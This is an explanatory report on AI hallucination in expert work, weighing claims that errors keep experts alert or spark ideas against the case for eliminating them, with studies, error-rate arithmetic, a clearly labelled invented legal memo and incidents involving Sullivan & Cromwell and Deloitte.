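# Hallucination in AI-assisted expert work: a safety net or a defect to be eliminated

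## What hallucination means and what is in dispute

A hallucination is plausible output from a language model that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. A chatbot hallucinates when it gives a lawyer the name, court and date of a case that never existed, or when it summarises a clinical trial and gets the result backwards. Language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants, which lawyers, doctors, consultants and researchers now use to draft, summarise and look things up. Many of the errors therefore reach people trained to spot them, which has led to disagreement about whether the errors might benefit those people.

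### How a language model writes

A language model generates text by predicting what comes next. To train one, developers split huge amounts of text into pieces, which are words or parts of words, and have the model predict the next piece at each point. The training process slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers after each error, and after enough adjustments the predictions become very good. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Later rounds of training make the model better at following instructions and holding a conversation, but it still writes one piece at a time.

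Nothing in that loop checks whether a sentence is true. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, the text that a model first learns from has no labels marking statements as true or false. Models learn spelling almost perfectly because it follows regular patterns. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, but a model can produce a plausible date even if the real one rarely or never appeared in its training data. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, it gave three different titles, all wrong.

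Good prose used to be decent evidence of competence, because writing a clear, well-organised legal argument took years of training. A language model can write that well whether or not its facts are right. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, had 81 people rate true and fabricated summaries. When readers had only the prose to go on, they gave the fabrications 6.28 on average and the true summaries 5.78, a difference small enough to be chance. Talking to the system may not help either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which assistants argued for assigned answers in short chats, and it found no evidence that they were more persuasive when the assigned answer was true. Specialists reading in their own field can judge by more than the prose, so whether experts catch hallucinations needs separate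 evidence.

### What counts as one

Researchers have not settled on a definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed the papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title at five major AI conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Others also count answers that express uncertainty. Kim and colleagues want to exclude these because, unlike a confident error, an expression of uncertainty gives the reader a cue to look elsewhere. On that view, abstention, where a model declines to answer or replies that it does not know, is not hallucination, even when it is unhelpful.

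The definition at the top has two halves because it covers two kinds of failure. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes failures of factuality, where the output conflicts with reality, from failures of faithfulness, where it departs from the material the user supplied. If an article reports that American regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the model writes in its summary that they rejected it, the summary is unfaithful, and a reader needs only the article to prove it. An unfaithful statement can still be true. If a summary of a patient's notes adds a correct fact that the notes don't support, a doctor who believes the fact came from the notes has been misled about what they contain.

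For an expert reviewing a draft, a more useful sorting goes by what it takes to find the error. Here is an invented memo of the kind a junior lawyer might get from a chatbot in late April:

> The client lost a civil suit against the Department of Veterans Affairs on 2 March. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) gives a party in a civil case 30 days to file a notice of appeal, which ended on 1 April. The client can still appeal, because under Rule 4(a)(5) the court must grant an extension to anyone who asks within a year. The court granted one to a hospitalized veteran in *Dunmore v. Secretary of Veterans Affairs* (8th Cir. 2016).

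*Dunmore* is a fabrication, a hallucination that invents something. No court decided it, and a search of a case-law database would turn up nothing.

The sentence about Rule 4(a)(5) misstates a real source. The rule does deal with extensions, but a court may grant one only to a party who asks within 30 days of the missed deadline and shows good cause or excusable neglect. A reviewer would catch the error by reading the rule, but not by only confirming that it exists.

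The most damaging error is in the sentence about 30 days, which states the general rule accurately. The memo leaves out Rule 4(a)(1)(B), which gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the client has until 1 May and needs no extension. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) uses this pair of rules to show how advice can be bad even when its citation is real and relevant. A careful reader might notice the exception here because it is in the next paragraph of the rule, but often the missing authority is in a different statute or case, and nothing in the draft points to it.

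Strictly speaking, an omission like this is not a hallucination, since the model has asserted nothing false. Taranukhin and Shwartz would define the term more broadly, with evaluators checking whether the authority for each consequential legal claim supports it on the facts of the case, in the relevant court and on the relevant date. The narrower definition usefully separates errors that take different work to find, but the same reviewer has to catch both, and the distinction doesn't matter to the client. The same problem arises in medicine. In *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice on type 2 diabetes, one participant said that an answer could sound professional and yet "sometimes it misses the one thing that truly matters".

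Omissions are easy to overlook in the statistics as well. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) reports that courts tend to separate fake cases and fake quotations from the trickier misstatements of real ones. The legal database Lexis plans to label four kinds of error: a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to a real citation, a fictional quotation and a fictional holding (the point of law that a case decides). *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) derives five kinds from real court filings, adding the wrong page number to a similar list. Both lists cover only errors in the citations a document contains, so neither has a category for an authority the document leaves out.

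### The two positions

The phrase "safety net" comes from the Prospect magazine essay *Why I am glad artificial intelligence "hallucinates"* (2023). The safety-net view is that experts benefit from tools that still make mistakes, because the mistakes keep them checking, show that their judgement is still needed and sometimes give them an idea. The opposing view is that hallucination is a reliability failure and that nobody should trust these systems in law, medicine, consulting or research until developers have removed it.

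"Safety net" bundles four claims that do not stand or fall together:

1. Errors mark machine work as machine work.
2. Errors keep experts alert.
3. Checking improves the expert's own thinking.
4. False outputs suggest ideas.

Errors can reveal that a machine wrote a text, which is useful to an examiner who suspects that a student has handed in a chatbot's essay but almost useless to a lawyer who asked a chatbot for a memo. The claim about alertness is a prediction that people will check less as errors become rarer. The claim about thinking requires only some reason to check, and errors are just one possible reason. A lawyer who reads the cases behind a memo may come to understand the law better even if every citation was sound.

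O'Reilly's *AI Hallucinations* describes an excellent ChatGPT explanation of a piece of software that mentioned a programming language feature which did not exist but would have made sense. The invented feature might well give a language designer an idea. Bown's *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong* gives a less useful example. GPT-4, asked to complete the title of a 2004 paper, supplied an ending from a different article, which would have left a reader who believed it with an incorrect citation.

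All of these claims, except the one about thinking, depend on somebody noticing the error. A hallucination that nobody spots does not mark anything or alert anyone, and the person who builds on it mistakes an idea for a fact.

"Defect" is just as loose a word. It can mean a fault that makes a model produce a false statement where a better model would produce a true one or abstain. Even this meaning is contested. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has argued that hallucination merely "looks like a bug" and is in a sense all that language models do, since the same process produces true and false outputs and people apply the label only to the false ones.

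A fault in the product is something else, because a company can add document search, citation checks and human review to an imperfect model, or neglect to. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle such errors, describes the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot misinformed a customer, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

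Another sense is breach of professional duty, which concerns the person who used the software. Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) explains that under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing personally certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that it meets the court's standards. The American Bar Association's model rules add duties of competence and of candour towards the court. LLRX's *It's Not the AI. It's the Lawyer* also places responsibility on the lawyer. In this sense, a lawyer who files one invented case is at fault even if the software got the other 99 right, while one who catches every invented case has done the job. People who see hallucination as a safety net can accept all of this, since it requires lawyers to check the output, so the dispute is about the model and the product.

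### What gets past the reviewer

Blanchard and colleagues divide what people call "catching" a hallucination into three acts. Skepticism is recognising that an output may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance is letting the output affect the decision. A junior lawyer with the memo above might doubt *Dunmore*, search for it, find nothing and strike it out. The same lawyer might look up the 30-day rule, see that the number matches and miss the error, which still counts as verification. The lawyer might also distrust the entire memo but use it anyway because a filing is due at midnight.

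The review deals mostly with chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients and employees, but the distinction also applies to specialists, and so does a weakness in the evidence. Of the 18 studies in the review's main table, nearly all measure reliance, six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. The safety-net position depends largely on skepticism, since it holds that errors make people doubtful and that doubt makes them check. Most studies measure only whether the person used the answer, so the earlier steps have to be inferred.

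The amount of error that reaches a client, a patient or a court depends on two numbers. Let p be the error rate, the share of a system's outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, and q the detection rate, the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and corrects. The share still wrong after review is the residual error:

residual error = p(1 − q)

Suppose a brief has 100 citations, 10% of them are false (p), and the reviewer catches 80% of the false ones (q). The reviewer then catches eight of the ten false citations, and the other two go to the judge.

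Ten per cent is a round number, but a plausible one. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The earlier GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations, the best of the mid-2024 GPT-4o versions 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, the newest model tested but now an old one, 6.57%. They counted only citations that matched no real case or had the wrong case name, so misstatements of real cases would be additional errors.

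Suppose a better system halves p to 5%. If the reviewer stays as careful as before, one false citation remains instead of two. If the reviewer relaxes and q falls to 60%, two remain, the same as with the worse system, and if q falls any further, the better system produces the worse brief. This is the safety-net argument in arithmetic form. The arithmetic is sound, but it cannot show whether reviewers actually relax, or by how much. It is also crude. Because q is an average, it can hide the fact that a reviewer catches nearly every invented case but hardly any omissions, and the formula gives a wrong page number the same weight as a wrong deadline. If p is zero, q no longer matters, which is why the people who call hallucination a defect focus on getting p to zero.

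The two positions disagree on four questions. Can developers bring p to zero, or close enough that the remaining errors are harmless? How high is q when experts review this kind of output? Does q fall as p falls? If so, can something other than the system's own mistakes keep q high, such as compulsory checks or known errors planted in the work?

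## The case that hallucinations help experts

The safety-net view in the Prospect essay grew out of a university teacher's worry about cheating. In autumn 2023 the teacher, probably the Oxford linguist Sarah Ogilvie, typed some of the year's essay questions into ChatGPT to see how easily students could pass off the answers as their own. The answers looked impressive until the teacher noticed misleading generalisations and invented citations under the names of established scholars. A novice could easily have missed these errors, but the teacher thought an assessor would catch them, and concluded that hallucinations were, for now, "the expert's friend".

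The essay opens with news of layoffs at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answered each other's questions until many of them began asking ChatGPT instead. After such news, chatbots' errors are reassuring because they suggest that specialists still have something chatbots lack. The essay also points out that "hallucination" was not always a negative term. In the mid-1980s, computer scientists such as Eric Mjolsness, who worked on neural networks that created images, saw hallucination more as a research opportunity than as a hindrance.

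How reliably false citations reveal machine-written essays depends on how common they are. If each citation has the same independent chance p of being false, an essay with n citations contains at least one false one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Liu and colleagues measured error rates for legal citations. At the GPT-3.5 models' rate of 25%, 94% of essays with ten citations would contain a false one. At the best GPT-4o version's rate of 1.23%, only 12% would, and an examiner who relied on false citations would miss the other 88%. The decline has not been steady, and GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57% would bring the figure back up to 49%. Still, the comfort lasts only while the errors do, as the essay that expresses it acknowledges with the words "for now". A student can also remove the evidence by looking up the ten references, though the teacher might reply that the student has then at least learned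 something about the literature.

The teacher's test was also easier than real marking, because the teacher had set the questions and had good reason to be suspicious, knowing that ChatGPT had written the answers. The teacher also could not count any errors that went unnoticed.

A harder objection is that experts and clients may have different interests. An examiner needs to know who wrote an essay, but a client who has lost a suit against a federal agency only needs to know the deadline for appealing. If a chatbot always got the deadline right, the client would be better off and some lawyers would lose work. The best reply is that clients usually can't judge a legal memo themselves, and an absurd error shows them that they need someone who can. A person who has read about chatbots inventing cases may hesitate to file an appeal on a chatbot's advice, which is a real benefit, although the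 errors themselves create the danger.

Another reply, suggested by Stack Overflow, is that if people stop consulting experts because the machine is usually right, too few practised experts may be left to catch its remaining mistakes. This would harm clients as well as lawyers. But this is a reason to keep people in practice, which a profession could do through training and supervised work even if its software never hallucinated.

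### Checking that turns up something else

The legal scholar John Lande argues that AI hallucinations make professionals' existing responsibilities more obvious. In Indisputably's *Could AI Hallucinations Improve Professional Thinking?*, a 2026 post summarising his article *The Surprising Value of AI Hallucinations*, he points out that lawyers, mediators, academics and journalists had to evaluate sources and question persuasive assertions long before AI. His argument doesn't depend on telling human work from machine work. Lande doesn't want more hallucinations, and he accepts that they create serious risks and that alarm among lawyers is justified. The regulators he follows take a similar view of existing responsibilities. In another post, he reports that the State Bar of California has proposed new comments on lawyers' use of AI, which explain how existing duties apply and add no new ones.

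Lande also makes a bolder claim, that checking a machine's work can improve the checker's own thinking. Someone who verifies an answer carefully may discover conflicting authorities, unstated assumptions, or an issue that everyone had overlooked. His model is the cite-checking that American law students do for the law reviews they edit. They look up each authority in an article and check whether it supports the sentence that relies on it. He thinks every law graduate now needs that skill, because a false citation may come from a colleague, an expert witness or the opposing lawyer.

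The memo about the veterans' department shows how this could work. The junior lawyer searches for *Dunmore*, finds nothing, and wonders whether any court has ever excused a client who was in hospital. The lawyer opens Rule 4 to find the test and reads from the top. Before reaching the part about extensions, the lawyer finds the 60-day exception that the memo left out. The fabricated case took a minute to expose, and it led the lawyer to an omission that nothing else in the memo would have revealed. If the memo had cited a real case, the lawyer might have confirmed that it existed and stopped there.

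The obvious objection is that the benefit came from reading the rule, which a lawyer can do without an invented case as a prompt. Lande could agree, since he describes these habits as ones that professionals "should use anyway". In his account, the hallucination pushes them to do so. His post contains no measurements of how much this push changes behaviour, only claims that hallucinations "may" or "could" have this effect. This report later covers experiments on whether errors keep people alert.

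A fabricated citation can also misdirect a reviewer's effort. Proving that a case doesn't exist can take longer than reading one that does, because a search that finds nothing may just be a bad search. A junior lawyer in a hurry might try three databases, delete *Dunmore* and never open the rule. Deleting the citation is the easiest response, but the lawyer learns nothing about appeals by doing it. Lande's benefit arises only when the reviewer goes on to read the real sources.

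The argument also depends on what the flawed tool is compared with. Replying to a reader's comment, Lande wrote that avoiding AI entirely may sacrifice substantial benefits. It makes sense to count the side benefits of a tool's flaws when the alternative is no tool. But if a more accurate tool is available, he would need to show that the extra errors teach lawyers enough to make up for the ones they miss, which is much harder to show.

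### Errors that are cheap to find

Programmers make a more modest and more easily tested version of the argument. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) responds to people who gave up on language models after one invented a function or a whole library. He argues that they were worrying about the wrong thing, because when someone runs the code, the program stops at the missing function with an error message. The developer can then fix the problem or paste the message back into the model. Some systems run their own code and correct it without help.

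Suppose a law firm asks a model for a program that lists its court deadlines in order. If the code calls a sorting function that doesn't exist, the program crashes and the firm finds out within seconds. But if it instead sorts the dates as text, the program runs without an error and puts 10 March above 2 March, because the character 1 comes before the character 2. Willison worries about the second kind of mistake. He warns that a model's code usually looks excellent, with sensible names and convincing comments, which can lull a developer into trusting it.

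The formula for residual error shows why he ranks them this way. Suppose that 10% of a model's programs contain an invented function and another 10% contain a silent mistake. Running the code exposes 99% of the invented functions, while the developer's review catches half of the silent mistakes. The share of programs still wrong is then

(0.10 × 0.01) + (0.10 × 0.50) = 0.051, or 5.1%

If the model's developers eliminated invented functions, the share would fall only to 5.0%. These numbers are made up, but whenever one kind of error is much easier to catch than another, making the easier one rarer achieves very little.

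This shows only that a certain kind of hallucination is nearly harmless, not that it helps. The complaint that prompted the post comes closer to supporting the safety-net view. Developers found an invented function and stopped trusting the tool, so an obvious error did make them doubt the rest of the code. Willison thinks they overreacted and gave up too soon. But a developer who kept using the tool and kept some of the doubt would be well placed to find the silent mistakes. He also recommends reviewing a model's code as practice in reading other people's, a skill he thinks many programmers neglect. Like Lande's similar argument about cite-checking, this one would still hold if the code contained no invented functions.

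Willison's ranking is also a reason not to find hallucinations reassuring. A week later, Krycho disputed the post in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, but accepted the ranking in his title. If invented functions are the least dangerous errors, a developer who has fixed them all still has to find the dangerous ones. Running a program also doesn't expose every error, because a computer executes only the parts it needs. An invented function in the code for leap years could go unnoticed until 29 February. Willison himself writes that he has regretted trusting rarely used branches that he had never run.

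Outside programming, easy checks catch fewer errors. A lawyer's closest equivalent to running code is searching a case-law database, which exposes *Dunmore* but not the misreading of Rule 4(a)(5). A doctor reading a summary of a patient's notes has no comparable check and has to read the notes. A later section discusses how far automatic checking of code and proofs can go.

### Hallucinations as a source of ideas

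The most ambitious argument is that false outputs are themselves valuable because they contain ideas. Goforth's *AI Hallucinations "can be remarkably useful"* quotes Amy McGovern, a computer scientist who directs a federal AI institute in the United States, who told the New York Times that hallucinations are "giving scientists new ideas". Bown reports a similar claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that hallucinations are a good thing because GPT's strength lies in its creativity. Bown objects that people are rather good at being creative without getting their facts wrong.

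Altman's claim has a serious argument behind it. New ideas and hallucinations both depart from what is on record. If the same process in a model produces both, training that penalizes every departure might suppress the ideas along with the errors. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in several ways.

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, compare language models to people who fill a gap in memory with a coherent story, without intending to deceive anyone. They used a classifier to score, from 0 to 1, how story-like the replies were in three collections of dialogue already labeled for hallucination. Hallucinated replies scored higher on average in every collection. The averages were 0.620 against 0.518 in the largest collection and 0.658 against 0.561 in the smallest. The difference was much smaller in the third, 0.655 against 0.638, where ChatGPT had produced the hallucinations.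 People had written the replies in the largest collection, so its result is better evidence about human storytelling than about language models.

Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies were more coherent, but the effect was tiny. Their statistic for how well story-likeness predicts coherence was 0.004, where 0 means no predictive value. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether readers benefit, and they plan experiments to find out. The finding could well be bad news for experts. Sui and colleagues cite research showing that a compelling story tends to persuade people better than a structured argument, so a story-like reply could make a lawyer more likely to accept false advice.

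Chen and Wang (2025), in *Valuable Hallucinations*, define a valuable hallucination as a proposition that is not true now but that someone could make true, such as a design for a building that does not exist. This definition covers designs and proposals, but not most of what a lawyer or doctor would call a hallucination, because nobody can now make it true that a court decided *Dunmore* in 2016.

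In Chen and Wang's main example, the model ChatGLM was asked to explain "CCCC formulas", which do not exist. It replied that the letters typically stand for Concentration, Composition, Cross-Interaction and Curvature, and that chemists use such formulas to describe mixtures. Chen and Wang think this could inspire research in thermodynamics. Perhaps it could, since the four factors might make a useful grouping. But any value would come from the grouping, not from the false claim that chemists already use it. A student who believed that claim would look for literature that doesn't exist.

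Chen and Wang also put 450 questions to another model, Qwen2.5, first with a plain prompt and then with one that told it to explain its reasoning, state its confidence and cite relevant information. The share of hallucinations they judged valuable rose from 6.45% (8 of 124) to 7.92% (8 of 101). The share rose only because the second prompt led to a net drop of 23 hallucinations while the number of valuable ones stayed the same. This is mildly encouraging for people who want to eliminate hallucination, since greater accuracy did not reduce the number of valuable ideas in this small test.

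### Invented descriptions of molecules

The most striking numbers come from drug discovery. In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a molecule's structure as a string of characters and asked yes-or-no questions about the molecule, such as whether it stops HIV from replicating or can pass from the blood into the brain. The models got either the string alone or the string with an English description, which came from PubChem, a reliable chemical database, or from a language model. The descriptions written by language models were full of hallucinations. Even the best model's descriptions scored only about 21% for factual consistency with reference texts from a specialised chemistry model.

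Yuan and colleagues tested seven models on five datasets. Each model's score is the percentage chance that it ranks a random molecule with the property above a random one without it, so guessing would score 50. The table gives each model's average over the five datasets. The last column shows the best result among the three sources of model-written descriptions that they feature in their main results.

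| Model answering | String only | With PubChem description | With best model-written description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.2 | 60.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 64.1 | 57.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.6 | 62.3 | 59.4 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 44.1 | 45.5 | 53.7 |
| ChemLLM-7B | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 65.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 56.1 | 55.3 |

Yuan and colleagues stress the gains, which look large. Llama-3.1-8B improved by almost 16 points over the string alone, and Falcon3-Mamba-7B did better with GPT-4o's descriptions than with the accurate ones. But both models started out worse than chance. Reversing Llama-3.1-8B's original rankings would have scored 58.3, slightly more than it achieved with the hallucinated descriptions. Reversing Falcon3-Mamba-7B's would have scored 55.9, which also beats its best result. A description that moves a model from worse than chance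 to just above it may be helping it understand the task, or may only be disrupting a consistent error.

Six of the seven models did better with accurate descriptions than with hallucinated ones. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because PubChem's descriptions name the compounds, and a model might recognise a well-known drug. A chemist choosing between the two would still take the accurate text.

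Yuan and colleagues also ran a test that bears more directly on whether the errors themselves helped. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Higher temperatures made the descriptions less accurate. If the errors were helping, the predictions should have improved as errors increased, but their scores stayed within three points of one another and showed no clear trend. Throughout the study, the researchers gave the descriptions only to another language model, not to a chemist who could judge whether they suggested a drug.

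### Does reducing hallucination cost ideas?

Later studies test the trade-off more directly. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) applied three methods of reducing hallucination to models solving programming problems and writing stories. They expected all three to make the models less creative. They measured the originality of the programs by the share of techniques absent from about 30 human solutions to the same problem, and the originality of the stories by the variety of their wording.

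In one method, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them and then revises the draft. This usually increased originality, by up to 12.5% for one small model on the programming problems and by 5% to 8% for two models on the stories. Retrieval, which gives the model documents to work from, made little difference, though Banerjee and colleagues tested it only on programming, with documents that suited the problems poorly. The remaining method compares the model's predictions at early and late stages of its internal processing and favours words that become more probable between them. It reduced originality slightly in most cases, and by around 8% in the worst. The fear that accuracy reduces imagination is therefore partly right, but the effect depends on how developers pursue accuracy, and having a model question its own draft seems to improve both.

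In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave six models 100 open-ended problems from ten scientific fields. Language models judged the answers, and human reviewers checked the classifications. When prompted to innovate rather than adhere strictly to facts, all six models produced a larger share of "intelligent hallucinations" and a smaller share of "defective" ones. GPT-4o's intelligent share rose from 9.6% to 18.6%, and its defective share fell from 1.3% to 0.5%. Retrieval reduced both kinds in every model, which is the best evidence in these studies that grounding a model in documents can lead it to produce fewer ideas.

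The label "intelligent hallucination" is misleading, however, because an answer didn't have to be false to earn it. It had to score at least 4 out of 5 for originality and for value, and at least 3 for feasibility. A sound proposal for a new battery would qualify, and most people would call that a good idea. So Yang and colleagues found that models produce more good ideas, and fewer factual errors, when asked for ideas.

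Ideas also need filtering, as Rodríguez Álvarez (2026) shows in *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, a small study he did while at secondary school. He asked AI models for new ways to desalinate water and to end parliamentary deadlock, and compared six set-ups over 180 runs. They ranged from a single prompt to a full system in which one model speculated and another used web searches to criticise its proposals. The single prompt produced, for example, a plan to move seawater with electric and magnetic fields, which would pump the water without removing the salt. In the full system, the critic rejected several similar schemes before the system produced a plan to trap water molecules in crystals that exclude salt.

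By Rodríguez Álvarez's measures, 14% of the hypotheses from the single prompt were specific, feasible and highly novel, compared with 44% from the full system and 66% from a model that only reviewed and revised its own answer. A language model judged feasibility, and novelty meant using different words from the simpler set-ups, so the exact figures don't mean much. He concludes that speculation gains value only through criticism and evaluation, and that his results do not show that hallucination is useful in itself.

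### Proteins that a laboratory can test

People who defend hallucination as a source of discoveries often point to protein design. Both Sui and colleagues and Yang and colleagues cite work from the laboratory of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (2021), Anishchenko, Baker and others started with random sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and used a neural network that predicts the shape a sequence will fold into. At first the network predicted no clear shape. Their program then changed each sequence a little at a time, keeping changes that made the predicted shape sharper, until it had a protein unlike any known natural one.

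The researchers called this hallucination, but it differs from a chatbot inventing a case. They set out to design proteins that did not exist, and everyone who handled the designs knew they were invented. The network was not a language model and was not answering a factual question. To test the designs, the researchers had bacteria produce 129 of them, and 27 gave well-behaved proteins whose measurements fitted the predicted structures. The researchers worked out the detailed structures of three, which closely matched the designs.

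The example supports part of the argument, because a network's output can go beyond anything in nature and still be right, and a rule against every unfamiliar output would have discarded the successes. But most of the 129 designs failed. The method works because a failed protein wastes some laboratory time but misleads nobody. An invented court case is more like a paper that reported all 129 designs as proteins already found in nature.

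### Would a labelled guess do as well?

Baker's method suggests an objection to the whole argument that hallucinations help by supplying ideas. If the value is in the idea, the model could present it openly as a proposal. ChatGLM could have suggested grouping four properties of mixtures without claiming that chemists already do so, which would have given the reader the same idea without a false belief. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a framework for studying AI hallucinations, makes the related point that the promised creativity remains in practice "unintended and uncontrolled divergence".

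A defender of hallucination can reply that a model often can't label its guesses because it can't distinguish them from its other statements. Chen and Wang's experiment supports this. They compared the confidence Qwen2.5 expressed in each answer with a score for how free the answer was of worthless invention, and found almost no correlation (0.009). A reader could not have used the model's confidence to tell facts from inventions. But a user who wants ideas can avoid the problem by asking for them, as the researchers did in Yang and colleagues' study, and treating every answer as a conjecture.

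The better reply is that people don't always know they need an idea. Nobody would have thought to ask for the invented language feature in the O'Reilly piece. A false assertion may also get more attention than a suggestion. A lawyer who believes a court once helped a hospitalised veteran may search harder for such a case, and might find a real one. None of these studies tests this by giving some experts a hallucination and others the same content with a label, then comparing what they come up with. For now, the case for leaving hallucinations unlabelled rests on anecdotes from people who noticed the error in time.

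## The case that hallucination is a defect to be eliminated

When nobody notices an error in time, it often harms other people more than the expert who missed it. A lawyer who files an invented case may get a fine, but the client can lose time or the motion, the other side pays its lawyers to look for a case that does not exist, and the judge has to sort it out. None of these people chose the software or agreed to check it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Judge Linda Kevins of New York complained in January 2026 that such filings waste the time and money of opponents and courts, and can harm the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions.

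People who call hallucination a defect therefore want to lower p, the error rate, and are reluctant to rely on q, the detection rate. A client cannot control q, because it depends on how carefully someone else checks the work that day. A lower p protects the client even if that person is tired.

### Two reviews that failed

On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, an elite New York law firm that advises OpenAI on the safe deployment of AI, filed an emergency motion in a federal bankruptcy court. In the case, which concerned Prince Global Holdings, liquidators were trying to trace billions of dollars in cryptocurrency for scam victims. Legal Cheek (2026) reports that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

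The firm already had safeguards against AI errors. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) quotes the apology that a partner, Andrew Dietderich, sent the judge on 18 April. The firm required lawyers to complete two training modules on AI and instructed them in its office manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". Dietderich admitted that the firm had not followed its AI policies when it prepared the motion. Its ordinary citation review then missed the AI's errors, along with others that seem to have been at least partly human. He attached a list of roughly 40 corrections for the motion and the papers filed with it. The errors included wrong volume numbers and quotations that weren't in the cases.

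Anyone who looks up one of these cases will see that the volume number is wrong or that the case isn't there, so the most likely explanation is that nobody looked up every citation. Joe Patrice estimates in Above the Law that the mistake set the liquidators back a couple of weeks.

The consulting firm Deloitte did review its AI's output, which makes its case more troubling. Australia's employment department hired Deloitte in December 2024 to examine the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later a journalist, alerted by a welfare academic, asked about four of the report's sources. Two were books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they did not exist. The third was an article that did not seem to exist either, and the fourth was a real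 article cited under the wrong title.

Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance in a letter (2025) that its staff had used AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They had given the tool the full list of sources. Staff trained in responsible AI use then reviewed the output and corrected some errors but not all.

The client had also looked at the footnotes. Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, nine of them broken links, according to emails later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). The invented books had no links, so this kind of check could not expose them. Under the timetable, the department had until the end of the next day to comment, and Deloitte had one more day to make changes.

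Further checks failed even after the journalist's questions. On 22 August Deloitte assured the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. By 27 August the journalist had found that the report quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The order contained neither the quotation nor paragraphs with those numbers, and was from the case whose summary the AI had shortened. Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a full review, and the firm sent a corrected version in September. The web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that the department replaced that version on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, which may or may not have been related to AI.

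Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations stood, and they may have. But six footnotes had cited different pages of the same non-existent book, and Deloitte replaced all six with one real chapter that Crawford had co-written. Perhaps the chapter supports all six passages and the tool had garbled its title, or perhaps somebody looked for a plausible substitute afterwards. The department could find out only by checking the chapter against the report, which it had paid Deloitte to do.

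The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations got some of its money back from Deloitte. In a letter among the department's further documents (2025), deputy secretary Tania Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of A$97,587 and complained that the firm had never told the department that AI caused the errors. The refund was less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

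An expert caught the errors, which a defender of the safety-net view could cite as support. The academic knew the field well enough to spot books that did not exist, but worked for neither Deloitte nor the department, and the report was already final.

### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that involve hallucinated material. It held 2,184 cases when he updated it on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a paper on how lawyers can know when to rely on AI, gives a higher but undated figure of 2,293. The total on 17 May was 1,455, so Charlotin added about five cases a day between then and 10 October, though some may have been older decisions he had only just found.

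Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case when a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated content. It leaves out mere allegations, apart from a few judgment calls. It therefore counts decisions and does not measure how many false citations lawyers file, what share of filings contain one, or how much damage the citations do. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they are right on the merits.

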